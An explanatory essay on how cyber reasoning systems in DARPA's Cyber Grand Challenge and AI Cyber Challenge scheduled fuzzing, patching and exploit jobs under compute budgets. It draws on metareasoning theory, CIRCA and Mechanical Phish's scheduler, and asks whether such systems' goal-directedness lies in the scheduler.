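# Schedulers and compute budgets in cyber reasoning systems, and whether their goal-directedness lies there

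## Cyber reasoning systems and the resources they divide

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities in other software without human intervention. The best-known examples come from two competitions run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the United States military: the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025. In each final, seven systems worked on many pieces of unfamiliar software at once, and their builders could not intervene. A search for bugs can continue indefinitely, so no system could run every analysis to completion on every target. Each needed a scheduler, the component that decides which jobs run, on which resources and for how long.

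### From a target to a tested patch

One target in the 2025 final, for example, was Shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy of about 19,000 lines of C. The organisers planted five memory errors in a single large function that parses JSON, a common text format for data. These details come from *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Several of its authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

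To attack a program like this, a machine needs a way to give it input. The organisers supplied a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to one part of the target. The cyber reasoning system compiles the target and harness together with a sanitizer, which is extra code that halts the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. It then starts a fuzzer, which repeatedly runs the harness on generated inputs, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and mutates those further. Eventually one of them may run past the end of a buffer in the JSON function, and the sanitizer stops the program. If the same input causes the same crash on a rerun, the system has a proof of vulnerability.

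Next, the system must determine whether the crash is new. This was hard on this target because the five errors differed only by line number, and systems that grouped crashes by function failed to tell them apart. A language model then receives the crash report and the relevant source code and writes a patch, here most likely a check on the length of the buffer. The system rebuilds the target, reruns the proof of vulnerability to check that the crash is gone, and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the model tries again with the failure in its prompt. The system submits patches that pass to the organisers, but they can still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues ran two patching tools on the same target in the laboratory, one of the patches stopped the crash and passed every automatic check, but left part of the program's encoding logic unreachable.

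Fuzzing can handle fairly large programs but tends to get stuck at checks, such as a password or a checksum, that random changes to the input almost never satisfy. The older remedy, symbolic execution, treats the input as a set of unknowns, follows a path through the code and solves for values that lead down that path. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), symbolic execution passes such checks well but scales badly, so the team's 2016 system, Mechanical Phish, ran the two techniques together.

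By 2025 language models had taken over much of this work. Six of the seven finalists had a model write short scripts that produce inputs for the fuzzer, and five built language-model agents to construct proofs of vulnerability. An agent is a language model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to complete a task. Theori (2025), which came third, built a system that can work without fuzzing. It first searches the source code for suspected bugs and filters them. An agent then tries to construct an input that triggers each remaining one, using one tool to ask questions about the source and another to debug. At the same time, a second agent writes a patch, before the bug is confirmed. When the system finds a crashing input, it runs that input on the patched program, and if the program still crashes, patching starts again.

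A single target therefore breaks up into many jobs: builds with different sanitizers, fuzzing runs on different harnesses, attempts at a proof, attempts at a patch, and retests. A worker is the component that carries out one such job. Much of the work produces nothing useful. About 99.9 per cent of the warnings from one of Theori's conventional analysers were false alarms, and a fuzzer can run for hours on a harness that reaches no bug. Dividing resources is a problem in its own right because nobody can tell in advance which jobs will succeed.

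### The 2016 final

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, all seven systems received the same compiled programs, written for a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls. Each system defended its own copies and attacked those of the other six. Team Shellphish count 95 rounds (the designers of the scoring rule count 96), each at least five minutes long, so the final took roughly eight hours or more. DARPA could introduce a new program in any round, kept each one live for at least ten rounds, and allowed up to 30 live at a time. A system might therefore have 30 programs to analyse, without knowing how many more would come, and could submit new attacks and patches every round.

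The scoring rule gave each program a score in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains that each program's score in a round was the product of availability, security and evaluation. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the worse of two scores, one for how well the defended copy still worked and one for how much slower or larger the patch had made it. Security was 2 if no opponent broke into that copy during the round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of opponents that the system successfully attacked, so a working exploit against two of the six gave 1.33. The designers multiplied the terms because they didn't want a team to win by excelling at only one task. A system's final score was the sum over all programs and rounds, so an exploit found early could raise the score in many rounds.

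Under this rule, even a perfect patch could lower a system's score. Replacing a program took it offline for one round, so its availability and score for that round were 0. If a system has no exploit, its evaluation stays at 1. When an opponent breaks into its copy every round, the unpatched program earns 1 point a round. A perfect patch gives up that point for one round and then earns 2 a round, so it breaks even after one round back online. But if nobody is attacking, the unpatched program already earns 2 a round, and patching it only loses 2 points. Price and colleagues note that a system that did nothing was still sure of 1 or 2 points per program per round. A system that found a fix therefore still had to decide whether to use it, and the right choice depended on its opponents.

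### The 2025 final

In the AI Cyber Challenge, each system worked alone on real open-source C and Java projects into which the organisers had inserted vulnerabilities. The systems no longer attacked each other. The scored round lasted about 143 hours and had 53 targets, called challenge projects, which were released in seven phases, with all the projects in a phase arriving together. Five had no harness and did not count towards the score. For 16 of the other 48, the task was to find vulnerabilities anywhere in the code. For the remaining 32, it was to find only those that a particular code change had introduced or exposed.

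The projects differed enormously. Libexif, a library that reads the data attached to photographs, has about 16,000 lines, and the network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million. Nor did the amount of visible work say much about what lay behind it. The project based on nDPI, a library for classifying network traffic, came with 55 harnesses and not one planted vulnerability, while shadowsocks-libev had one harness and five. A rule that gave every harness equal time would have spent 55 times as much on the first as on the second. The systems could not know this, since the organisers did not disclose how many vulnerabilities a project contained. (Time on nDPI was not necessarily wasted, as genuine bugs that nobody had planted also scored.)

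Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. An even split across the 53 projects would give each one roughly $1,600 for computing and $940 in credits. The two budgets were separate, and under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), submissions did not count if a system made them after exceeding either budget.

This was a change from the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) specified the same cluster for every system, three machines with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory each, and routed all language-model calls through one central proxy. Each system had four hours and $100 of model calls per challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, a preview of the final by the security company that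 went on to finish second. In the final, each team ran its own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud and could choose to rent stronger machines for fuzzing, graphics processors for its own models, or more capacity for a difficult project.

The difference matters for scheduling because unspent money can be saved for later, while idle processor time is lost. On a fixed cluster, the only sensible thing to do with a free machine is to give it a job. With a cloud budget, a dollar saved in the first phase can still be spent in the seventh, so the system has to decide how much to spend now as well as what to spend it on. The builders could not make these decisions during the round. DARPA cut off their access to the cloud accounts when it opened, so their policy for dividing the budget had to be in the software by then.

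The scoring rule set the terms of the trade. A proof of vulnerability was worth 2 points and a patch 6, each multiplied by a factor for time:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × length of the challenge window)

The factor fell in a straight line from 1 at the start of the window to 0.5 at the deadline. A patch submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points. Even one submitted at the last moment earned 3, more than the 2 points for an instant proof of vulnerability, so speed could never make a proof worth more than a patch. The patch also had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for the same vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) describes a third way of scoring, judging whether a static-analysis warning was true, which earned fewer points. A system could also link a proof to the patch that fixed the vulnerability.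 A correct link earned a bonus of half the pair's combined value, and an incorrect one led to a deduction.

The total for each project was then multiplied by a figure for accuracy:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a system's counted submissions on that project that were accurate. As r falls, the multiplier drops slowly at first. It is 0.9999 when nine submissions out of ten are accurate, about 0.94 when one out of two is, and 0.59 when one out of five is. A duplicate of a valid proof of vulnerability did not lower r, but a duplicate patch counted as an error. A system could therefore submit a few speculative patches on a project, but not many, without losing much of its score. It could also submit a proof as soon as it had one, and Zhang and colleagues found that all seven systems did so.

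Teams earned no points for unspent money. DARPA listed efficient use of resources among the qualities it might recognise, but only with honours that did not affect the score, and Theori likewise describes the amount spent as irrelevant to the scoring. Under these rules, money was useful only for what a system could buy with it before the round ended. Even so, no system spent nearly all of its budget. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 of the $945,000 available, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

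### Two levels of decision

A cyber reasoning system makes decisions at two levels. At the object level it analyses software by doing things like mutating an input, tracing a crash to its cause or moving a bounds check. At the meta level it decides which of those analyses to run. Theori's system, for example, started three copies of its proof-writing agent on each suspected bug, each using a different language model, and terminated the other two when one succeeded. The copies worked at the object level when they used their debuggers, while the decisions to start three copies and terminate two were at the meta level.

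The scheduler makes the meta-level choices. The orchestrator is the wider layer around it that creates jobs and passes results between components, for instance by turning a new crash into a request for a patch. In practice, the two are often mixed together in the same code.

An individual worker's behavior depends on little beyond its own job. A fuzzer on one harness behaves the same way whether there are two other live projects or twenty. A patching job would produce the same result if patches were worth one point instead of six, unless someone has put the scoring rule into its prompt. The competing projects, the remaining hours and the remaining money are weighed together only where the system chooses among jobs. If each worker performs a bounded job, is the component that chooses among the jobs the part that pursues a goal?

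The idea that a cyber reasoning system's goal-directedness lies in its scheduler and compute budget is somewhat plausible, at least if pursuing a goal means that a system's choices depend on their effect on some outcome and adapt when that effect changes. But the goal may instead belong to the designers, who wrote the priorities that the scheduler applies. It may also lie in the submission rules, which determine which results leave the system and follow the scoring formula more closely than any job queue does. Or it may belong to the system as a whole and not to any part of it.

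The language-model agents are hard to place at a single level. An agent that has failed twice to trigger a bug and decides to inspect a different function is choosing its next computation, which is a small meta-level decision. Even a plain fuzzer contains a small scheduler that picks the next input to mutate. And some components called schedulers only assign the next job in the queue to the next free machine.

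## The theory of choosing what to compute

A scheduler needs a theory of what to compute if it tries to pick the most useful job rather than just assigning the next job to the next free machine. Artificial intelligence researchers were working on that problem decades before the AI Cyber Challenge. They call it metareasoning, in which a program reasons about its own computations to decide which to run and when to stop and act. In foundational work from around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied when a program should stop deliberating, and Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean studied how it should divide its time among several problems. *Controlling Deliberation in a Markov Decision Process-Based Agent* (Alexander, Raja and Musliner, 2008) summarises both lines of work. David Musliner later worked on cyber reasoning systems for both of DARPA's contests.

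### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated a computation as an action with a price. Running it is worthwhile only if the program can expect to act better afterwards, and by enough to cover the cost:

value of computation = E[U(best action after computing)] − U(best action now) − cost

U is utility, a number for how good an action's outcome is expected to be. In the AI Cyber Challenge, it can be points. E is the expected value, the average over the computation's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

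Suppose a system holds a patch that has a 0.6 chance of being correct. A correct patch earns 6 points, and suppose a wrong one loses 1 point by lowering the accuracy multiplier. Submitting the patch now is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. If a test could establish for certain whether the patch was correct, the system could withhold it when it was wrong, and the average would rise to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The test is therefore worth 0.4 points, minus the value of the resources it uses. If the patch had only a 0.1 chance of being correct, submitting it untested would lose 0.3 points on average, so the system should withhold it, and the same test would be worth 0.6 points. If the patch were certain to be correct, the test would be worth nothing, because no result could change the decision to submit.

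The cost term depends on the contest. In the 2025 final, the cost of a job was whatever else the same money could have bought, plus any points lost through delay. On a challenge with a twelve-hour window, for example, a 6-point patch lost 0.25 points for each hour of delay.

### Why programs settle for an approximation

The formula is easy to apply to a single computation but hard to apply to a series, because the worth of a job depends on which jobs the system will run afterwards, and that depends on how this one turns out. An exact solution has to work through all the resulting branches. Alexander and colleagues calculate that in their scheduling program, n available actions, each with q possible levels of quality, c possible costs and d possible durations, lead to n × q × c × d possible next states. Ten jobs, each with two possible results, one cost and three possible durations, would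 give 60 states after one step and, if ten jobs remained available throughout, about 778 million branches after five.

The calculation also uses processor time that the jobs could have had. A program could try to work out how long to spend on the choice, but working that out takes time too, and so on without end. In *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments*, Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach (2003) give two reasons for approximating: full versions of the problem are intractable, and some lead to this kind of infinite regress.

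Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by looking only one step ahead. A meta-greedy algorithm estimates the value of each computation as though the program had to act immediately after it, then runs the one with the highest value. This requires one estimate per computation instead of a tree of possibilities. Researchers also call this rule myopic.

Boddy and Dean worked with anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to return a better one if given more time. An algorithm's performance profile records how the quality of its answer rises with time. Boddy and Dean used these profiles to decide how much time to give each problem, which they called deliberation scheduling.

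If every profile rises steeply at first and then levels off, and all the problems share one deadline, a scheduler does well with a greedy rule that gives the next minute to the problem where it would produce the largest gain. The rule fails when a profile starts out flat. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the Wireshark projects took 492 seconds to build, and there is nothing to fuzz until the build finishes. A scheduler that compared only the gain from the next minute would never start the build.

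Profiles also have to be obtained, and Alexander and colleagues measured theirs. Their program planned ahead by expanding a set of possible future states, pausing at intervals to derive a new plan from them. The time needed to derive a plan rose roughly in proportion to the number of states up to about 60,000, then increased much faster. The cause seemed to be garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory. Improving the program's memory use made the curve much smoother, but the researchers had to keep refitting it because of other changes to the code.

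The main rule that did best in their experiments did not estimate the value of a new plan. It used the profile only to predict how long replanning would take, and started replanning when that time had fallen to a set fraction of the time since the last replanning. With a fraction of one tenth, a replanning expected to take two seconds would start 20 seconds after the last one. A rule like this roughly fixes the share of time spent planning, and it takes much less computation than estimating the value of each computation. It can also waste effort when nothing has changed, or wait too long when a lot has, so the researchers added secondary rules for special cases.

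Profiles are probably harder to get right for a cyber reasoning system than for their program, because the system's builders can measure a fuzzer's performance only on software other than its eventual targets.

### Patching against fuzzing

A small example shows where the myopic rule goes wrong. The probabilities are invented, but the point values are from the 2025 final, ignoring the time factor. A system has one free core-hour (one processor core for one hour) and must choose between two jobs. The patch job has a 0.5 chance of earning 6 points. The fuzzing job has a 0.02 chance of finding a proof of vulnerability, which is worth 2 points and would create a new patch job just like the first.

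| Job | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.5 × 6 | 3.0 |
| Fuzzing, myopic | 0.02 × 2 | 0.04 |
| Fuzzing, counting the patch it may open | 0.02 × (2 + 0.5 × 6) | 0.10 |

The last figure leaves out the compute time for the follow-on patch job. That job runs only in the 2 per cent of cases where the fuzzing succeeds, so the two jobs together take 1.02 core-hours on average and yield about 0.098 points per core-hour.

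With these numbers, the greedy choice is correct, because patching comes first on either calculation by a factor of at least 30. The greedy choice can be wrong once the good patch jobs run out. Suppose the only ones left are retries on bugs that the patcher has already failed to fix several times, each with a 0.01 chance of success. A retry has a myopic value of 0.06, which is more than fuzzing's 0.04, so a greedy scheduler keeps retrying. If there were enough retries to fill 100 core-hours, they would earn 6 points on average, whereas fuzzing, together with the patch jobs it opened, would have earned about 9.8.

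The scheduler has now starved the fuzzer, meaning that the fuzzing job waits indefinitely because some other job always ranks above it. This kind of starvation tends to perpetuate itself, because without fuzzing the system gets no new proofs, and so no new patch jobs with good odds, which leaves only those with poor odds in the queue.

In this example, the greedy rule errs only on patch jobs with a chance of success between about 0.7 and 1.6 per cent. Below that range the rule switches to fuzzing anyway, and above it patching is the better choice. The flaw is much worse for jobs that score no points directly, such as compiling a target or calling a model to write starting inputs for a fuzzer. The myopic value of these jobs is negative because they use compute without an immediate return, so a strictly greedy scheduler would never run them and the system would never find a bug.

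Designers can get around this in several ways. They can fix the build as the first step, so that the scheduler doesn't weigh it against anything. They can credit fuzzing with part of the value of the patches that follow, as in the last row of the table, though they then have to guess how easy it will be to patch a bug that nobody has found yet. Or they can reserve a share of the processors for fuzzing, regardless of the estimates. They still have to divide that share among targets, and *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) finds that giving every program equal time is not the best way to do it.

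The credit fuzzing deserves also depends on the rest of the system. The calculation above assumes that a patch job can't start without a proof, but three of the 2025 finalists' systems, including Theori's, didn't need one. Such a system would have produced some of the patches without fuzzing, so fuzzing should get credit only for the others.

### CIRCA: scheduling a planner in flight

Musliner had earlier worked on CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, which controlled simulated unmanned aircraft on missions divided into phases. For each phase, a planner wrote a controller that specified how the aircraft should react to threats it might meet and which actions it needed to take to reach its goals. The planner's running time varied widely, and a controller was useless if it arrived after its phase had ended.

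CIRCA therefore scheduled the planner's time. The scheduler had to choose which phase to plan for next and which of that phase's threats and goals to include. A phase with two threats and one goal gave seven possible planning jobs, from each item alone to all three together. Including more items produced a better controller but took longer. The researchers had measured how likely the planner was to finish within a given time for different numbers of threats and goals, so they had something close to Boddy and Dean's performance profiles.

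The scheduler was a short loop written in Lisp. On each pass, it ranked the waiting tasks, ran the one with the highest priority and processed any incoming messages. Some priorities were constants, such as the one for installing a finished controller, which almost always came first. For planning jobs, the loop could calculate the priority from the expected time to finish, the expected improvement to the mission and when the aircraft would need the result.

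To compare rules for choosing the next planning job, Musliner and colleagues flew three simulated aircraft that differed only in the rule they used through the same mission. Reaching the second phase earned 20 units of utility and each later phase 4, while destroying either of two targets earned 200. One target was in the attack phase and the other in the egress phase, as the aircraft left. *Deliberation Scheduling for Planning in Real-Time* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2005) gives the length of take-off as 30 seconds and of the other three phases as 120 seconds each. In those three phases the aircraft had to expect three types of missile, each with a 40 or 50 per cent chance of destroying an aircraft that had no plan for it. The mission began as soon as there was a plan for take-off, so almost all the planning took place in flight, and there was not enough time to plan for everything.

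The first aircraft always ran the job with the shortest expected time. It survived both missiles it met, but it earned little because it had no plan to destroy either target when it reached them. Its rule ignored the value of a plan, and the aircraft sometimes replaced a plan that covered a target with a plan that didn't.

The second aircraft used the greedy rule, choosing the job that would add most to the mission's expected utility. It survived the first missile attack, but a second missile destroyed it in the attack phase. There had been ample time to plan both a defence against that missile and an attack on the target in the next phase. The greedy rule put planning for the later target first because that target was worth 200 units, and the rule ignored how much sooner the defence was needed.

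The third aircraft used the greedy rule but discounted future utility, more heavily the further away it was. It had a plan for every threat that appeared, destroyed both targets and earned the maximum possible utility.

The greedy aircraft's mistake is related to the one in the fuzzing example but needs a different remedy. The aircraft did a job that could wait before one that couldn't, and a discount corrects this by favouring urgent work. In the fuzzing example, the greedy rule undervalues a job because its main benefit comes later, through another job. A discount makes this worse by reducing the credit for the later patch. A scheduler for a cyber reasoning system faces both problems, so discounting alone won't be enough.

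The three flights are weak evidence because they all come from a single scenario, which the researchers built to show the rules behaving differently. The greedy aircraft also ended with more utility than the shortest-first one, even though a missile destroyed it, presumably because it had already hit the first target. Surviving to the next phase added very little utility compared with hitting a target.

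The case for greedy rules rests more on the group's previous experiments, which used a simplified Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. This model was small enough to solve exactly. Compared with the exact solution, the greedy rule gave a good trade-off between quality and computing time, and discounting helped it avoid some of its poor choices. But the model gave every planning job a fixed duration and left out how well a plan achieved the mission's goals. Solving the model exactly with such features added would have required too much computation, so the group could not compare the rules with an optimum in the realistic version.

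If the researchers had made the targets worthless, the second and third aircraft could have planned in a different order, but the first would have planned exactly as before. This difference matters for the question of goals.

### FUZZBUSTER and FUZZBOMB

Musliner later moved to Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), a research company in Minneapolis, and turned to software security. *FUZZBUSTER* (Musliner, Rye and colleagues, 2011) describes a system meant to give computers an adaptive immunity to attack. The system ran on the machine it protected, looked for faults in the installed applications, narrowed down their causes and repaired the faults.

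FUZZBUSTER scheduled several fuzzing and repair tools across many applications, so its jobs were already close to those of a cyber reasoning system. *Meta-control for Adaptive Cybersecurity in FUZZBUSTER* (Musliner, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) describes its scheduling rule as greedy. The rule took into account repair deadlines, how exploitable a vulnerability looked, when the affected applications would be in use, and how well each tool was likely to perform. Most of these factors have a counterpart in CIRCA. For example, an application's next scheduled use resembles the start of a mission phase, because a repair is most valuable before then and can wait if the application won't be used soon.

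A greedy rule needs a measure of improvement, which is less obvious for security software than for a simulated mission because a repair may close a vulnerability but break a feature. In *Self-Adaptation Metrics for Active Cybersecurity*, Musliner, Friedman and colleagues (2013) used one kind of test case to measure an application's security and another to measure its functionality, and compared two policies for balancing them. In their tests, FUZZBUSTER could temporarily give up some functionality to make the machine safer, then restore it after finding a better repair. These results concern which repairs to accept, and do not show that greedy scheduling found or fixed more faults than a simpler order of work would have.

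SIFT built FUZZBOMB for the Cyber Grand Challenge, but it was not among the seven systems in the 2016 final. Thomsen's *SIFT IARPA Source Code LighteningTalk* describes it in one line as a cyber reasoning system that "manages distributed agents to test and evaluate hypothesis". The agents here are separate programs, not language models, and a hypothesis might be that a certain input can crash a certain target. So the jobs had spread from one machine to many, under some form of central control. Thomsen's description doesn't include the rule for choosing among them. The greedy rule of 2013 is a reasonable guess, since several people worked on both systems. Missing the final doesn't settle whether the scheduling was good, since a system could fail to qualify for many other reasons.

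### What remained in Lacrosse

Musliner and Michael Pelican, who had worked together on CIRCA and FUZZBUSTER, returned for the AI Cyber Challenge as members of Team Lacrosse. Zhang and colleagues, including both men, write that the team's system used a "Lisp-based task distributor" to coordinate fuzzing, patching and analysis. In the same sentence they cite the FUZZBOMB article, the 2013 paper on FUZZBUSTER's meta-control, and OpenMIND, a 2021 system by Musliner and others for planning in situations its designers had not foreseen.

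This establishes a line of descent and the kinds of job the distributor handled, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how it ranked those jobs, whether it estimated the points a job might earn, or whether it gave fuzzing any credit for later patches.

Some of Lacrosse's other decisions look more like fixed rules than like calculations of value. When Lacrosse had a patch but no proof of the vulnerability, it held the patch until 30 minutes before the deadline. Waiting has some value, since a proof might turn up in the meantime and show whether the patch works, but it also lowers the score. With a twelve-hour window, a 6-point patch submitted 30 minutes before the deadline earns about 3.1 points. A system that applied Russell and Wefald's formula would weigh the chance of a proof against the lost points for every patch, and would submit a promising one early. Lacrosse used the same time for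 all of them. The other two teams with this kind of patch also chose fixed times. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and also took into account its success with earlier patches, while Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the window had passed. Lacrosse's patcher also followed a set order, moving from cheaper to more expensive language models.

The distributor may still have used a calculated priority, because a system can combine constant and calculated priorities. CIRCA used constant priorities for installing controllers and calculated ones for planning. The final provides little evidence about how well the distributor chose, because the machine running Lacrosse's master scheduler ran out of memory and the system never recovered.

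Lacrosse demonstrably kept the early work's arrangement, in which a central Lisp program gives tasks to specialised components, and some of the people who built it. Whether it also kept the decision theory is an open question. The arrangement alone is not enough to assume so, because in CIRCA the same loop could run the shortest-first, greedy and discounted rules with only a change to the function that calculated priorities. A task distributor in Lisp could use any of these rules or a plain queue. The code should show which Lacrosse uses, and the AIxCC archive lists public releases from both the semifinal and the final.

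## Scheduling in the Cyber Grand Challenge

The scheduler in Mechanical Phish, which finished third in the 2016 final, is much better documented than the one in Lacrosse. Team Shellphish described the design at length and released the code, which no other finalist had done by January 2017. The scheduler, Meister, ranked jobs by priority and ran as many as would fit on the hardware. The team wrote most of the system in about three months. Much of the design follows from the need to run for ten hours without human help.

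### How Meister filled the cluster

*Mechanical Phish* (2018), a retrospective by Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and other members of the team, reports that DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. The cluster was fixed, so any idle core was wasted.

The components of Mechanical Phish communicated only through Farnsworth, a database that held the programs in play, the crashes, the exploits and the patches. Each kind of job had its own creator, a piece of code that read the database and proposed jobs, each with a priority. For example, one creator proposed fuzzing jobs and another attempts to turn crashes into exploits.

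Meister sorted the proposed jobs from highest to lowest priority and started them in that order until the servers ran out of free cores or memory. It launched them with Kubernetes, which starts and restarts programs across a group of machines. If the cluster was full and a higher-priority job appeared, Meister killed lower-priority ones to make room, which is known as preemption. It did not start more jobs than the servers could hold, which was sensible because in the team's tests jobs regularly failed for lack of memory and whole servers stopped responding.

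A job's priority depended on its kind and on the state of the game. The team's articles describe the rules but give no numbers. An attempt to build an exploit had a lower priority if the crash behind it was unreliable, and work on a program that DARPA had withdrawn had no priority. In slides from August 2016, Team Shellphish say that when cores were idle, the system reran its stored test inputs to look for any that leaked secret data, which counted as an exploit in the final. The exact priorities should be in the code, which is public through Shellphish's *Mechanical Phish* page on GitHub.

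### One round with four jobs

In this example, the priorities and core counts are invented. One server has 20 cores and more than enough memory. At the start of the round, three jobs fill it: a patch for program B, fuzzing on program C, and an attempt to exploit an unreliable crash in program D. Then a fuzzer on another server finds a reliable crash in program A. The exploit creator reads the crash from the database and proposes a fourth job, which Meister ranks first.

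| Job | Priority | Cores | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a reliable crash in A | 90 | 8 | 8 |
| Patch B | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Fuzz C | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| Exploit an unreliable crash in D | 30 | 8 | 28 |

The first three jobs in the table use all 20 cores, so Meister kills the job on D and starts the one on A. Suppose DARPA withdraws program C when the next round begins. Fuzzing C is now worthless, and its 8 cores become free. The crash in D is still in the database, so the job's creator proposes it again and Meister starts it. The second attempt has to begin from scratch unless the first saved something to the database.

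The example also shows a weakness of sorting by priority alone. Suppose 8 cores are free, two jobs have a priority of 50 and need 4 cores each, and a third has a priority of 90 and needs all 8. If priorities measured value, running the two smaller jobs would be worth 100, but Meister would run the third job, worth 90. Like the greedy rules in the previous section, Meister's rule takes the highest-ranked job first, but it doesn't divide a job's priority by the number of cores it needs.

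### A scheduler without memory

Meister and its creator components were stateless. They kept no record of their own between decisions and began each one with a fresh analysis of the database. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a later version of the system, explains that this kept the organising components simple, because they did not have to track their earlier choices.

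It also made failures easier to recover from. If Meister crashed, Kubernetes restarted it, Meister read the database again, and the jobs already running continued as long as the creators still rated them as important. Farnsworth was the one part of Mechanical Phish itself that could not be stateless, so the team ran five copies of the database on different servers. In tests, the system kept exploiting and patching with up to two-thirds of the cluster down. Lacrosse's master scheduler, by contrast, never recovered from its failure in 2025.

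The drawback was that the system kept results but not the scheduler's reasons for its decisions. Suppose Meister kills the job on D three times, each time a minute before it would have finished. The fourth proposal is the same as the first unless someone has written a rule that searches the database for earlier attempts and raises the priority. Learning during the game has the same problem. If attempts on a certain type of crash keep failing, their priority stays the same unless a rule lowers it. The team's articles mention neither kind of rule.

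Meister did not plan, though a stateless program can do so by working out a new plan from the current data every time it runs. Its list contained only jobs that could start now, and each creator set its priorities without input from the others. The creators affected one another only through results, as when a new crash in the database led to a new exploit job. So nothing calculated how much fuzzing was worth for the exploits and patches it might lead to. Any credit fuzzing received for them was included in a number that a programmer had chosen beforehand.

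### Scriba and the decision to submit

Meister decided what to compute, and a separate component, Scriba, chose which of the resulting exploits and patches to submit and when. A third component, Ambassador, was the only one that sent submissions to DARPA's server. It also fetched the state of the game and wrote it to the database for the other components to read.

Scriba's rule for exploits was to attack as early and as often as possible. The team found only one reason to hold back, which was that a victim might copy the exploit, but the system couldn't reliably tell whether an opponent already had its own.

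Deciding when to patch was harder, because under the 2016 scoring rule each patch took a program offline for a round. Team Shellphish considered four policies: never patch, patch when an opponent breaks in, patch after launching its own exploit, or always patch. The team thought patching after a break-in would be ideal but found it very difficult to detect a successful attack. It chose to always patch, a decision made only a few hours before the final began, according to the 2018 retrospective.

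Scriba submitted the best available patch in its second round with a program, unless the system had a working exploit. In that case, Scriba waited one more round so that the exploit could run against the other teams first. If the performance figures that DARPA returned for the patched program fell below a threshold, Scriba restored the original program and never patched it again.

The policy rested on a guess that opponents would exploit about 70 per cent of the programs. The team took this figure from the share of programs that systems had managed to crash in the qualifying round. A rough calculation shows why it mattered so much. Taking a program offline when nobody is attacking it costs 2 points, and a perfect patch then saves 1 point for each round of attacks it blocks. If p is the chance that opponents exploit the program at all, and k is the number of rounds of attacks that the patch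 would block, patching is worthwhile when

p × k > 2

If p is 0.7, the patch has to block about three rounds of attacks. But the seven finalists together exploited only 20 of the 82 programs in the final, or 24 per cent. If p is 0.24, the patch has to block more than eight rounds of attacks, and DARPA guaranteed only ten rounds of play for each program.

The patches were also worse than the team had expected. On older programs, under 2 per cent of patches had broken the program or slowed it too much, so the team stopped testing them for performance. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because the program no longer worked and seven because it ran too slowly.

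Scriba's threshold also caused problems. After Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply for two rounds. The system withdrew the patches for those programs, which increased downtime and reduced security. Two other teams told Team Shellphish that they had seen similar effects, so the fault was probably in how DARPA measured performance.

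### Crashes that never became exploits

During the final, Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but generated exploits for only 15. Part of the gap was unrelated to scheduling. A stray check made one tool reject every target that consisted of several cooperating programs, so the system could not exploit any of them. Team Shellphish attribute the rest to scheduling problems that they had not been able to identify by the time they wrote. This diagnosis is tentative because the team reached it by elimination. Another possible reason, given in the 2018 retrospective, is that the exploitation tool relied on a fixed set of techniques and could not go back and prepare a program's memory before triggering a bug, the way a human attacker often would.

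The team understood another fault better. Their Kubernetes configuration could not start jobs as fast as Meister's queue supplied them, so part of the cluster stood idle while jobs were queued. They discovered this a few days before the final and added workarounds, but had no time to fix the cause. Better priorities would have helped only a little, because they could have changed which jobs went first but not how quickly Kubernetes started them.

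A third fault affected the analysis of network traffic, which could have provided evidence of attacks by other teams. Because of a bug, the job that copied this traffic downloaded the entire history of the game every minute. The history kept growing until the job exceeded its time limit, and the system analysed no traffic after round 15.

Mechanical Phish also lost points between choosing patches and submitting them. Scriba and Ambassador were sometimes out of sync about whether a round had ended, so the system submitted different patches for the same program in different rounds, and each submission took the program offline again. It made 107 patch submissions, the second-highest number in the final.

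### Replaying the final with other patching rules

After the contest, the team recalculated their score under three other policies.

| Policy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |
| Connect and do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

These totals count availability out of 100, so a program that nobody exploits earns up to 200 points a round rather than 2.

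To simulate never patching, the team assumed that once anyone had used an exploit for a program against any opponent, it would succeed against Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. This is harsh, because a real opponent might have attacked later or less reliably. To simulate patching after an attack, they kept the patches from the final, delayed them until Mechanical Phish had launched its own exploit, and used the performance figures that DARPA had returned. The system would then have patched at most the 15 programs it exploited. For the last row, they subtracted all the points earned by attacking from the never-patching result.

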